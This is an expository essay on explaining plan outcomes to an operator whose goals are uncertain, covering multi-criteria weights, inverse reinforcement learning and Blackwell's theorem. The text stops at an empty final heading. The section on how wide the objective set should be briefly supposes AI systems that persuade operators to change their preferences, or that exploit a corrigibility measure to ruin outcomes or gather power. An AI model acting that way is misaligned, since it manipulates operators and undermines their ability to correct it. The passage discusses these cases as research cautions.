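# Explaining the outcomes of actions to an operator whose goals and limits are not fully known

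## What such an explanation must achieve

Many automated systems propose actions that a person must approve, change or reject. A route planner might suggest sending a delivery van round the ring road instead of through the centre, or a scheduling program might suggest moving a surgery to Thursday. The person usually wants to know what the action will lead to and why it is better than the obvious alternative. Researchers have built programs that answer such questions since the expert systems of the 1970s, which applied a specialist's rules and could display the chain of rules behind an answer. The subject now draws on decision theory, automated planning and research into language models, the systems behind chatbots.

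To show that one action is better than another, a system has to know what the person wants, and it knows this only in part. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, a book on planning systems that work alongside people, call the gap between a person's true preferences and a system's estimate of them "insurmountable". Asking outright does not close it, because people often cannot put numbers on their own priorities; Arcidiacono, Corrente and Greco (2023), in *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis*, consider it too demanding to assume that they can. (The reverse problem, in which a person watches a machine and has to work out the machine's goal, has a literature of its own, which Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, sort into kinds.)

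### Terms and a running example

The *operator* is the person who directs the system, receives the explanation and decides what to do with it. An *objective* is a rule that ranks outcomes, such as a set of weights on speed, safety and economy. A *constraint* is a limit that rules out an option however good it is otherwise. The *objective set* contains every combination of objectives and constraints that the operator might plausibly have, with or without probabilities attached.

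An *outcome claim* states what an action leads to, such as "the van arrives at 9.40", without judging whether that is good. A *comparison claim* states that one option is at least as good as another for this operator, such as "the ring road is at least as good as the centre". A system that does not know the operator's objective can often make outcome claims with confidence but can only guess at comparison claims.

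Suppose a system has three plans to offer and predicts how each will score on a common scale where higher is better.

| Plan | Speed | Safety | Economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| B | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The operator gives speed, safety and economy the nonnegative weights w1, w2 and w3, which sum to 1. A plan's value is the weighted sum of its scores, so A's value is 8w1 + 4w2 + 6w3. This is the simplest model in multi-criteria decision aiding, the field that helps people choose between options that differ in several respects.

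A minus C is 4w1 + w3, which cannot be negative, so A is at least as good as C under every weighting. A minus B is 3w1 − 3w2 + w3, which can be positive or negative, so A is at least as good as B for some operators but not for others. Adding a safety floor of 5 as a constraint would rule out A and C, leaving only B whatever the weights. The example has no such floor unless the text mentions one.

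### True, faithful, useful

When a system recommends A and adds a sentence of explanation, asking whether that sentence is good may mean asking whether it is true of the world, faithful to the system, or useful to this operator. People often confuse these questions, but an explanation can fail on any one of these criteria and still meet the other two.

A statement is true if it matches the world. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formalizes this strictly. It defines a way of answering questions about a quantity as truthful if there is zero probability that the answer differs from the quantity's actual value, which is determined by an objective model of the world rather than the agent's own model. If the system predicts a safety score of 4 for plan A and the plan delivers 2, then "A scores 4 on safety" was false, even if the system reported its prediction honestly. Honesty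 is a weaker requirement. *Honest but Wrong* (2026) counts an assertion as honest if the speaker believes it, even if it is false.

An explanation is *faithful* if it matches what the system actually predicts and what actually led to its choice. Suppose the system ranked the plans on economy alone, then explained its choice of A by pointing out, correctly, that A is the fastest. An operator who took speed to be the reason would expect the system to pick the fastest plan again tomorrow. Sreedharan and colleagues make the same point with a loan. If a bank's system gives lack of collateral as its reason for refusing an applicant, it should no longer refuse once the applicant produces collateral. American law requires a lender who turns someone down to send a notice of the principal reasons, which must reflect the real basis of the decision (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026, *Navigating Disagreement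 Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*). One common test of faithfulness, which *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) adopts, is whether the explanation helps an observer predict the system's behaviour on related inputs, but Shanklin and colleagues show that rival measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

An explanation's usefulness depends on the listener. "A scores 6 on economy" may be true and faithful, but it is useless to an operator who cares only about safety.

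Several authors draw these distinctions slightly differently. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) separate "decision accuracy" (whether the system's judgement was right) from "explanation accuracy" (whether the explanation describes how the system reached it), and both from whether the explanation is "meaningful" to the recipient. They warn that the last two can conflict, since a full account of the system's processing may be unreadable unless some of it is left out. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) observe that a language model can get an answer wrong and still explain faithfully how it arrived there. They seem right to put faithfulness first, because nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, although a faithful one may still be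 too technical to act on.

The operator's satisfaction is a poor guide to whether an explanation has these three properties. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that people can be happy with a misleading explanation that fits what they wanted to hear, and they advise against training systems to produce whatever explanations please their users. Where mistakes have serious consequences, an explanation needs all three properties. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) similarly requires explanations used in high-stakes clinical decisions to be meaningful, traceable to what they explain, and factually correct.

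### What goes wrong with a single guess

A system could take a shortcut by guessing the operator's objective and explaining the plans as if the guess were right. If it has no information about the objective, equal weights may seem fair. They give A a value of 6, B about 5.7 and C about 4.3, so the system reports that A is the best plan.

Now take an operator whose weights are 0.2 on speed, 0.6 on safety and 0.2 on economy. For this operator, A is worth 5.2 and B is worth 6.2, so the announcement is false, even though every score in the table may be exact. Nothing in the announcement shows that it rested on a guess. Arcidiacono and colleagues describe choosing one value function, out of the many that fit what a person has said, as "arbitrary and meaningless to some extent", and here the person has said nothing, so every weighting fits.

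If all weightings are equally likely, the guess would mislead for the 37.5% of them where B is better, and "A is at least as good as B" is correct for the remaining 62.5%. Because the weights sum to 1, each possible weighting is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for pure speed, pure safety and pure economy. A and B tie along the line 3w1 − 3w2 + w3 = 0, and B is better on the side containing the safety corner. The line crosses the edge from safety to speed halfway along and the edge from safety to economy three quarters of the way along, so it cuts off 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 of the triangle's area.

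That number is the claim's *coverage*: the probability, over the objective set, that an explanation is correct. "A is at least as good as C" has a coverage of 100%. For comparison claims, decision analysts have long computed the same quantity under the name of pairwise winning index, the probability that one option beats another when the weights are uncertain. (Arcidiacono and colleagues define it with a strict preference, but ties have zero probability here.)

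### What to demand, and what it costs

The most demanding standard is that an explanation be correct for every objective in the set. This standard needs no probabilities, and the operator need not worry whether the system has guessed their objective correctly. Decision analysts use the term *necessary preference* for a comparison that holds under every objective compatible with what the person has said. "A is at least as good as C" meets this standard, but the system cannot rank A and B under it in either direction. In practice, options like C are easy to reject, and the hard choices tend to be like the one between A and B.

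The standard can also discard useful information. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) compares eleven configurations in a simulated hospital setting, with weights fitted to language models in the roles of patient, physician and operations. When the study instead used one common interval of possible weights to find the robust choice, the calculation no longer included what distinguished the fitted weights of two of the roles. The guarantee of being "correct for every objective" also applies only within the chosen interval, so it does not cover an operator whose real weights lie outside it.

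A weaker standard asks for correctness over a stated share of the objective set, say 60%. "A is at least as good as B" now qualifies, but it is wrong for more than a third of the weightings, and the share depends on an assumption about probabilities. *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model* (2026) notes that the choice of distribution may influence the conclusions, and in the example of A and B it does so drastically. Suppose the system learns that the operator cares about safety at least as much as about speed. This rules out half of the triangle, where A always wins, so the coverage of "A is at least as good as B" falls from 62.5% to 25%. If the system had instead learned that the operator cares about speed at least as much as about safety, the coverage would have risen to 100%.

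A percentage alone also doesn't show which operators the errors affect. *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (2026) reverses the calculation to find which weights would put each option first. For B, the average of those weights is roughly 17% on speed, 58% on safety and 25% on economy. The 37.5% are therefore the safety-minded operators rather than a random group, and a system that accepts being right for the other 62.5% fails them every time.

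The remaining standard is bounded loss. The recommendation may not be the operator's favourite, but the system limits how much worse it can be. The usual measure is regret, the value lost by not taking the best available choice. The worst-case regret is 3 points for both plans, since an operator who cares only about safety loses 3 points with A and one who cares only about speed loses 3 points with B. The worst case alone therefore cannot separate the plans. If the operator can accept a loss of one point, the claim "A is at most one point worse than B" has a coverage of about 83%, because most of the weightings that favour B favour it only slightly. In a real case from the hospital study, mean weights and fitted weights selected different configurations, but at the mean weights the difference was worth only 0.20%.

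Bounded loss requires someone to decide that losing one point is tolerable. A point must also mean the same thing for speed as for safety, which is easy to stipulate in an example but hard to establish in a hospital. Bounded loss also doesn't prevent constraint violations. If the operator has a safety floor of 5, plan A is unacceptable no matter how much loss is tolerated.

It makes sense to first seek an explanation that is correct under every objective, since this requires the least from the operator and assumes the least about them. If that fails, the share of objectives under which the explanation is correct, or a bound on the loss, is still informative, provided the system states the assumption behind it.

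### Is a good explanation always relative to a goal?

Leake (1991), in *Goal-based Explanation Evaluation*, argued that an explanation can be good only for some purpose. Suppose a company had bad management and high local taxes, and either was enough to bankrupt it. For a local politician who wants to prevent the next bankruptcy, "high taxes" is the better explanation, because government can lower taxes but cannot replace managers. A shareholder in a company in a low-tax state learns more from "bad management". Both explanations are correct, but an explanation may be "valid without being useful", as Leake puts it. Listing every cause is not an option, since a real bankruptcy depends on countless factors, so someone has to pick a few. Leake also considers a round of layoffs from nine points of view, including those of a laid-off worker, the manager who ordered the cuts and the owner of another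 factory, and finds a different explanation suitable for each.

If that is right, a system cannot determine what a good explanation would be unless the operator's goal is known. Leake's program ACCEPTER, which judged explanations of surprising news stories, did not face this problem because a user typed in the purpose.

*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) gives the goal-relative view a modern mathematical form. It treats the listener as someone with a decision to make, and measures how good an explanation is by the listener's expected reward after hearing it minus their expected reward without it. The result can be negative, in which case it would have been better to give no explanation.

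The goal affects which explanation is relevant, but not whether a claim about an outcome is true. Leake's account and that of Harding and colleagues both allow for this distinction. Leake's politician and shareholder disagree about which explanation helps, but neither disputes what happened to the company. Leake also describes a used-car salesman in the film *Breaking Away* who blames a stalled engine on expensive petrol, a false explanation that serves his purpose well. Harding and colleagues likewise count a "because" statement as true only if the thing it cites was a cause, and they calculate its goodness separately.

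In the example, the reply holds for statements of the scores. "Plan A scores 8 on speed, 4 on safety and 6 on economy" is true or false whatever the weights, even if an operator who cares only about safety ignores two of the three numbers. The reply does not hold for comparisons in general, because they are statements about the operator. The truth of "A is at least as good as B" changes with the weights, although "A is at least as good as C" is true for all of them.

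A weakness of the reply is that an explanation made only of true outcome claims can still do harm through what it leaves out. Suppose the operator with weights 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 is leaning towards B, and the system remarks that A is faster and cheaper than B. The remark is true under every objective, but the operator, hearing nothing about safety, switches to A, and the value of the choice drops from 6.2 to 5.2. On Harding and colleagues' subtraction, the remark has a goodness of −1. What an explanation can safely leave out therefore depends on the operator's goal, as Leake argued.

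So Leake is right about selection, but the system can select without knowing the operator's true goal. It can report every outcome that matters under some plausible objective, which in the example means all three scores. Harding and colleagues allow for a speaker who is unsure which decision the listener faces by summing the rewards across the possible decisions, weighted by each decision's probability. That helps, but an average can hide the cases where the favored plan is worse. If all weightings are equally likely, A beats B by a third of a point on average but is the worse plan for 37.5% of them.

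People are less strict about truth than this would suggest. *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments in which speakers cared about both what listeners believed and what they then did, and gave up some of one for the other when the two conflicted. A system that is unsure of its operator's objective has much less justification for that trade, since it would be saying something false for a benefit it can only guess at. It does better to behave like the "combined" speaker in *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (2021), which improves the listener's beliefs relevant to the decision and leaves the decision to the listener.

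Leake's paper also gives an example of how to proceed when the facts stay unsettled. A policeman does not have to find out whether a murderer acted from jealousy or for money, as long as both theories point to the same person. Similarly, we can conclude that "A is at least as good as C" without knowing the weights, because all the possible weights lead to the same answer.

The system's builders first describe the objectives and constraints the operator might have. The system then reports outcomes and justifies the comparisons it can. It corrects misunderstandings, if possible with a *conformant explanation*, which works for every model of the task the operator might hold, and it shows any *goal conflict*, a set of goals that no available plan can achieve together. If no single explanation fits every operator, the system asks questions and gives a *conditional explanation*, which branches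 on the answers. The final step is to check the explanations, first against the system itself and then with people.

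## Describing what the operator might want

The objective set can be a region of weights, a probability distribution over reward functions, a list of goals or a list of hard limits. Each form leaves something out, and many applications need to combine two.

### Ways to write the set down

The region of possible weights starts as the whole triangle of weightings and can shrink each time the operator states a comparison. Suppose the operator says that a delivery trip scoring 6 on speed, 6 on safety and 5 on economy was better than one scoring 4, 7 and 5. In the weighted-sum model, this means 2w1 − w2 ≥ 0, so safety has at most twice the weight of speed. This removes the third of the triangle next to the safety corner. If the remaining weightings are equally likely, the coverage of "A is at least as good as B" rises from 62.5% to 87.5%. Some comparisons don't shrink the region. For example,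 a preference for B over C implies only that w1 + 3w2 is positive, which is true for practically everyone.

A region needs no probabilities, but it cannot show that some weightings inside it are far more likely than others. It also treats each statement as exact, so one careless answer can permanently exclude the operator's real weights. Finally, it has the same limits as the weighted sum. For example, if extra speed is worth nothing to the operator once the van is on time, no point in the triangle describes that operator.

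A *reward function* assigns a number to each thing that can happen at each step of a task, on the assumption that the operator wants the highest total. A probability distribution over reward functions can represent a belief such as "the operator probably cares most about safety", and a careless answer can count as weak evidence instead of a fact. In *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) applies this even to a fully written-out objective. Because a designer writes an objective with particular situations in mind, he treats it as a proxy and uses Bayesian inference to infer a distribution over what the designer might really want. Someone must still choose the starting probabilities, and a reward function given a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the operator later says or does.

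A goal is a condition that a plan either meets or misses. Only plan A meets "speed of at least 6", only plan B meets "safety of at least 6", and all three plans meet "economy of at least 5". People often express what they want this way ("get it there before ten"), and a program can check a list of goals one by one. But goals don't allow for degrees. If the goal is a safety score of at least 6, a plan that scores 5.9 fails just as plan A does with its 4.

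Hard limits rule out outcomes that cross a threshold, but ranking the remaining outcomes requires something else, such as weights. Hard limits are also difficult to handle because the number of possible combinations grows quickly. With ten possible limits, each of which may or may not apply, there are 1,024 combinations.

### Why a limit is not just a large weight

Representing a safety rule as a very large weight on safety, instead of as a limit, fails even in small cases. For example, an operator might insist on a safety score of at least 5 but otherwise care mostly about speed. If we add a plan D that scores 6 on speed, 5 on safety and 5 on economy, this operator prefers B to A, because A breaks the rule, and D to B, because both satisfy the rule and D is faster. A weighted sum puts B above A only if safety weighs more than speed, and D above B only if speed weighs more than twice as much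 as safety, so no weights reproduce both choices.

The objective set therefore needs a separate entry for the rule. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the operator has this rule, independently of their weights, and that all weightings are equally likely. Then A is permissible with probability 0.8 and at least as good as B with probability 0.625, so the probability that both are true is 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5.

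B is the right choice in the other half of the cases. Either the rule applies and B is the only plan left (0.2), or it does not apply and the weights favour B (0.8 × 0.375 = 0.3). A one-in-five chance of an unmentioned rule therefore removes all of A's lead. It also weakens the comparison between A and C, the only one that looked certain. A still scores at least as well as C under every weighting, but the statement "A is permissible and at least as good as C" has a coverage of only 80%.

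The multiplication assumes independence, which is doubtful here because people who weight safety heavily seem more likely to have a safety rule. If everyone with the rule already preferred B, the 0.5 would rise to 0.625. If everyone with the rule would otherwise have preferred A, it would fall to 0.425. A system should report the two uncertainties separately ("if you have no minimum for safety, then...") rather than merge them into one percentage, because the operator can easily say whether they have such a rule.

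### Where the set comes from

An operator's statements are the most direct evidence of what they want, but operators tend to mention only what they expect to matter. Past choices fill some of the gaps. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, a branch of machine learning, infers a reward function from behaviour, and economists do much the same under the name of dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of both fields by Rawat and Rust (2026), describes what they believe is the largest published application. Researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

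An operator's past choices are a poor source of information about their limits. If every route last year scored 6 or more on safety, an operator with a minimum of 5 would have made the same choices as one with no minimum.

The operator's surprise at a recommendation is a third source, and *Explanation through Reward Model Reconciliation using POMDP Tree Search* (Kraske, Saksena and colleagues, 2023) shows how to use it. Its example is a dispatcher with two repairpeople and three locations where heating and cooling equipment may break down. The penalty for an unrepaired fault is 250 at location 1 and 125 at each of the others. At one point all three locations have faults, and the algorithm sends both repairpeople to location 1. A user who expected them to spread out might propose sending one to location 2 instead.

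The method then looks for weights under which the user's proposal is at least as good as the algorithm's choice. Many sets of weights meet this condition, so it picks the set closest to the algorithm's own, measured by the sum of the absolute changes. The algorithm's five weights, three for the locations and two for wages, all start at 1. The weight for location 1 drops to 0.68 and the others barely change. The system can then tell the user that they seem to give the penalty at location 1 about 70% of the weight the algorithm gives it. This either reminds the user of the higher penalty or gives them something to dispute.

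The same calculation works for the van. Suppose the system assumed equal weights and recommended A, but the operator expected B. The smallest change that brings B level with A moves a little weight from speed to safety, giving about 28% on speed, 39% on safety and 33% on economy. But an operator with weights of 20%, 60% and 20% would also have expected B. Of all the weights that make B at least as good as A, the estimate is the closest to the system's assumed weights, so it tends to understate the disagreement. Kraske and colleagues acknowledge that the problem is underspecified and that the estimate can be poor when the user's weights are far from the algorithm's. If an explanation must hold across the objective set, it is safer to keep the whole region of weights that fit the operator's expectation and use the single estimate only as a topic for discussion.

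Kraske and colleagues also assume that the user understands the features and differs only in how to weight them. But an operator might prefer B because of a safety floor. With the 20% chance of a floor used above, B is the right choice in 50% of all cases, and the floor accounts for 20 of those 50 percentage points. A single preference for B therefore raises the probability of a floor from 20% to 40%. The operator may also prefer B because they have a different idea of how safe plan A is.

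### What behaviour cannot reveal

More observations do not remove all of this ambiguity. Suppose the ring road always gets a driver there on time, the route through the centre does so half the time, and an operator keeps choosing the ring road. The operator may value an on-time arrival at 1 and a late one at 0, which gives the ring road a value of 1 and the centre an average of 0.5. Or they may not care about punctuality but like the ring road itself, valuing it at 1 and the centre at 0.5. Both reward functions give each road the same expected value, so they predict the same choices, including how often an imperfect chooser would pick the worse road.

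Now roadworks make every trip on the ring road late but don't affect the centre. The punctual operator switches to the centre, and the other stays on the ring road. The explanation "the centre is better for you today" would be true for the first and false for the second, even though their records are identical.

There is a second kind of ambiguity, which needs a formula. Let r(s, a) be the reward for taking action a in situation s, and let h be any function that assigns a number to each situation. The reward function

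r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β·E[h(s′)] − h(s)

produces exactly the same behaviour as r. Here s′ is the next situation, E is the average over where the action might lead, and β is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The change works like a deposit, paid out on arrival in a situation and taken back on leaving it. Over a long enough journey the payments cancel apart from a fixed amount that depends on the starting point, so every plan's total shifts equally and the ranking stays the same.

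For a standard model of a noisy but sensible chooser, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that behaviour identifies a reward function only up to such a function of the situation. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a version for more general settings, where behaviour also leaves the reward undetermined in cases that never arise under it. For example, if an operator never sends vans out at night, their behaviour doesn't reveal the reward they assign to night driving.

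When several reward functions fit the same behaviour, a common remedy is to add an assumption that selects one. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses a normalization to pick a unique representative. Econometricians often assume that they know the reward for one action in every situation. Rawat and Rust call this assumption "far from innocuous" because, if it is wrong, a model can fit past behaviour perfectly and still mispredict what people do when conditions change.

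How much this ambiguity matters depends on where the system uses the result. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that the ambiguity is harmless if the operator chooses noisily in the way the model assumes and the environment stays the same. Every reward function that fits the operator's behaviour then ranks all possible ways of behaving in the same order. An operator who always picks the best option reveals less, and the system usually has little basis for comparing two options that such an operator always rejects.

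The guarantee no longer holds if the environment changes. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where a small distance means that little can go wrong if one is used in place of the other. Two reward functions that fit the same behaviour can be at distance 1 if the consequences of actions differ even slightly between the environment where the reward function is learned and the one where it is used, or if the discount differs. Their analysis leaves out environments with constraints, so it does not cover hidden limits.

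These worst cases rule out a guarantee, but they don't show that typical estimates are useless. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model of human behaviour caused large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the model improved.

Rawat and Rust report two ways to reduce the ambiguity. Watching the same person in two environments that work differently enough can identify the reward up to a constant. In the van example, the roadworks provide the second environment. Some predictions are also the same under every reward function that fits the person's behaviour, so they can be made without finding the true one. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) takes a similar approach to predicting AI systems. It looks for the set of actions that remain possible given what an observer cannot know about the system's model of the world,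 without trying to identify that model. Necessary preferences are based on the same idea.

### What the operator believes

All of these inferences assume that the system knows what the operator thought they were choosing. Suppose the operator approves plan A over plan B. The system infers that 3w1 − 3w2 + w3 ≥ 0 and rules out the 37.5% of weightings where B is better. But suppose the operator had misread A's safety score as 7. They then compared scores of 8, 7 and 6 with scores of 5, 7 and 5, so A looked at least as good on every count, and their approval contained no information about the weights. The system has therefore excluded every safety-minded operator without evidence, and this operator may be one of them.

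Skalse and Abate show that if the system's model of what actions lead to differs from the model behind the operator's choices, even by an arbitrarily small amount, the error in the inferred reward is not guaranteed to stay below 0.5 on their scale. Learning the operator's reward function and way of choosing at the same time does not solve the problem either. Skalse and Abate cite impossibility results by Armstrong and Mindermann, which show that a learner biased toward simple answers will always have degenerate solutions available.

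Economists usually assume that people's beliefs are correct and infer their goals from their actions. Occasionally they know the goal and can infer the beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which the researchers could safely assume that the players wanted to win, so they used the players' serves to work out what they believed about their chances.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose explicitly modelling what the evaluator believes the AI did. They start from an experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour. A system that modelled the evaluator's belief that the hand had grasped the ball could credit the reward to grasping.

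In their model, the person's rating is a weighted sum, as in the van example, but of the features the person believes are present instead of the real ones. Given those beliefs, the ratings narrow down the person's values but may leave some ambiguity. None remains if the believed feature scores are varied enough that every possible set of scores is a weighted sum of them. An operator who read the table correctly and gave A, B and C exact numerical ratings would reveal all three weights, because none of the three rows is a weighted sum of the other two. If the operator mistook B for a copy of A, the ratings would give only two independent equations for the three weights.

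The requirement to know the beliefs is a heavy one. Lang and Forré relax it by accepting a broader belief model, as long as it can represent everything the true one can, and they suggest building such models from large pretrained AI systems. The work is theoretical, and that last step is only a proposal. For now, a system can at least ask whether the operator has seen the real scores before it treats a choice as evidence about weights. (Planning researchers also write uncertainty of this kind into the model of the task itself, as annotations on the parts that the operator may see differently.)

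### How wide to make it

A distribution over what the operator might want can follow the system's best guess and narrow as evidence comes in, or it can be kept wide on purpose. Max Harms chose a wide distribution in his formal work on *corrigibility*, the property of an AI system that leaves the people directing it able to correct it. He defines a person's power as how much better the outcome is, by that person's own values, when their action comes from those values instead of from values drawn at random. In one of his examples, a queen values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50, and orders her favourite 90% of the time. If her servants always bring what she orders, her power is about 57. If they ignore her orders and read her favourite food from her body language, her power is zero, even though she gets her favourite more often.

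The random values come from a fixed distribution that favours simple value functions, not from the system's estimate of what the person wants. Harms fixes the distribution because a system built to increase this measure could otherwise raise its score by changing which values people are likely to have, for example by making them more random. And if the values came from the system's estimate, and that estimate narrowed to a single set of values, the measure would be zero whatever the person did.

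Explanations carry a similar danger. If a system scores itself by coverage under its own best guess of what operators want, it can raise its score by persuading them to care more about speed. The claim "A is at least as good as B" then becomes correct more often, even though the plans haven't changed. Scoring against a fixed set of objectives removes that reward for persuasion.

Harms calls the weighting by simplicity somewhat arbitrary and the measure intractable to compute at scale. He also acknowledges that, in one version, a system might refuse to use up resources because people might later want almost anything, and no evidence about their likely wishes would change that. He later found a worse fault. The measure subtracts how well things turn out when the action comes from random values, and a system could exploit this by ruining the world exactly when people's actions match their values,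 as they normally do, because the two terms cancel in those cases. Without the subtracted term, a vague instruction would leave the system free to serve whatever most simple values favour, which might include gathering power. Harms has since discarded the formalism except as a cautionary tale, though he still considers corrigibility a promising aim.

His argument for a fixed distribution still seems to hold for coverage, because the fault lies in the subtraction and coverage involves none. But a set that never narrows would stay the same even if the operator said outright that safety comes first. A reasonable compromise is to use a wide set for guarantees, narrow it only in response to what the operator says or chooses without prompting, and report the coverage under the best guess separately.

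### When the real objective is missing

Even a wide set can omit something the operator cares about. In a thesis, Hadfield-Menell studies a robot that follows a person's orders but may depart from them when it expects to do better. If its model of the person's preferences omits something they care about, some chance of it taking worse actions remains however long it watches them. The thesis also gives general conditions under which optimizing any fixed, incomplete description of someone's preferences leads to arbitrarily large losses.

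Sometimes the operator's preferences reveal the omission. Suppose the operator firmly prefers C to A. A is at least as good as C under every weighting, with a tie only when safety is all that matters, so no point in the triangle fits this preference. C may be quieter and pass fewer schools, the operator may have an upper limit on speed, or they may have misread the table. The system cannot tell from the choice alone which explanation is right, so it has to ask. Deciding which question to ask first is a separate problem.

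A system that allows for mistakes in the operator's choices may miss the warning, since it can treat the preference for C as a mistake. It then has to look for patterns, such as "mistakes" that always occur in residential streets, or estimated weights that keep shifting from week to week. If all of last year's routes were equally quiet, the omission has no detectable effect until the options include a noisy one.

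Adding the missing attribute gives the operator one more score to read for every plan, and it can remove a guarantee. Suppose we add quietness to the table, with a score of 3 for A and 6 for C. A minus C becomes 4w1 + w3 − 3w4, where w4 is the weight on quietness, and this can be negative. If all weightings of the four attributes are equally likely, the coverage of "A is at least as good as C" falls from 100% to about 68%, and the example loses its only guarantee about A. If A and C were equally quiet, the guarantee would still hold, so the attributes to look for first are those on which the options differ.

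## Reporting outcomes and probabilities that any operator can use

A system that does not know the operator's objective can still make claims about outcomes and let the operator judge them. Deciding how much to report is harder. If the system leaves out a score or rounds a probability, it may remove what one operator needed, and it doesn't know whether it is talking to that operator. In 1951 the statistician David Blackwell worked out when a shorter report is as useful as a longer one to every decision-maker.

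### When one report is at least as good for everyone

In Blackwell's theory, a report is a rule for sending messages. For each state of the world θ (each way the facts might be), the rule gives the probability σ(s | θ) of sending message s. A complete and exact report sends a different message in every state. A *garbling* of σ is a report that someone could produce from σ's messages without knowing anything else about the state:

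σ′(s′ | θ) = Σ γ(s′ | s) · σ(s | θ), summed over all messages s

The rule γ turns message s into message s′ with some probability. It can add noise or merge several messages into one, but it cannot depend on θ.

*Blackwell's theorem* states that σ is at least as useful as σ′ for every set of actions, every way of valuing the results and every prior belief if and only if σ′ is a garbling of σ. Usefulness here is the average payoff to an operator who updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule and then takes the best action.

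One half of the theorem is easy to see. An operator who receives σ can apply the rule γ themselves, with dice if necessary, and then act as they would have on σ′. They can therefore do at least as well with σ as with σ′.

*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) proves the other half with a short geometric argument. Each report makes certain patterns of behaviour possible, where a pattern gives the probability of each action in each state. The patterns possible with σ form a convex region. If σ′ allowed a pattern outside that region, a flat surface would separate the pattern from the region, and the surface's coefficients would be payoffs under which σ′ is strictly more useful. So if σ is at least as useful under all payoffs, every pattern possible with σ′ must also be possible with σ. One such pattern is to repeat each message from σ′ as the action. Someone with σ can therefore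 produce the same messages, and the rule for doing so is the γ in the formula.

An example from the same text shows why the theorem has to cover every objective. Suppose a sensor is right three times out of four about whether a road is icy, and ice is as likely as no ice. One reading leaves the operator 75% sure. Two independent readings leave them 90% sure if the readings agree and 50% sure if they don't. An operator who only wants to guess right as often as possible succeeds 75% of the time either way, so the second reading doesn't help them. But an operator who closes the road only when at least 80% sure of ice can never close it after one reading, and can after two if both indicate ice. A single reading is a garbling of the pair, since anyone can ignore one of the two. A system that doesn't know which operator it has should therefore give both readings.

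Often neither of two reports is a garbling of the other. Wang (2026), in *Complementary Information Sources*, describes a case with three states, which could be a van arriving early, on time or late. One report reveals only whether the van will be early, and the other only whether it will be late. Each is better for some operators, so the theorem does not rank them. Measuring how much information each report contains doesn't settle such cases either. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) explains that the usefulness of information for a given decision depends on how much of it is relevant to that decision. Economy scores to three decimal places may contain more information than one word about safety, but they don't help an operator who cares only about safety.

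The theorem is about averages over all the states, so a true and informative message can still make a particular decision worse. For example, the operator who was leaning towards plan B lost a point by switching to A after hearing that A was faster and cheaper. Averaged over many trips, an operator who reasons well gains from hearing about speed and economy, or at least loses nothing.

### What an omission costs

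The full table is at least as useful as any part of it, because a system can produce the part by deleting columns. Deleting the safety column makes situations that differ only in safety look the same, which can lead some operators to choose a worse plan. For an operator who puts weights of 0.2 on speed, 0.7 on safety and 0.1 on economy, plan A is worth 5.0 and plan B is worth 6.4. If this operator hears only that A is better on speed and economy, and assumes that the plans are equally safe, they pick A and lose 1.4 points.

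Now suppose the system knows that the operator cares about speed at least as much as about safety. A is then at least as good as B under every remaining weighting. The operator still picks A after hearing only about speed and economy, but leaving out safety now does no harm.

Whether safety can be left out depends on the actual scores. If A scored 0 on safety instead of 4, an operator with weights of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1 would value A at 4.2 and B at 5.9, and leaving out safety would mislead them even though they care about speed just as much. A system therefore has to look at the scores it plans to omit before it can decide that omitting them is harmless. A policy of never mentioning safety to speed-minded operators would eventually do damage.

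The same calculation works for each column. The figures below are based on the assumptions that all weightings are equally likely and that the operator treats a missing score as no difference between the plans.

| Column left out | Weightings for which the operator picks the wrong plan | Average loss when wrong | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 37.5% | 1 point | 3 points |
| Speed | 37.5% | 1 point | 3 points |
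| Economy | 12.5% | 1/3 point | 1 point |

If one column has to go, it should be economy, because the two plans are only one point apart there. Knowing more about the operator can change which columns can be left out. For an operator who cares about speed at least as much as safety, leaving out either safety or economy does no harm, but leaving out speed can still lead them to pick B.

Dropping a row from the table can do less harm than dropping a column. Plan A is at least as good as plan C under every weighting, so the system can leave C out without making any operator worse off, and the table shrinks from nine numbers to six. (Larger problems need their own methods for proving such comparisons.) Statisticians have a stricter version of this idea, the *sufficient statistic*, which *On Experiments* (van Rooyen, 2025) describes as a summary that loses none of the information in the original,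 so that everyone can decide equally well from either. Leaving out C loses information, but no operator in this objective set can use it.

### Merging two risks into "low risk"

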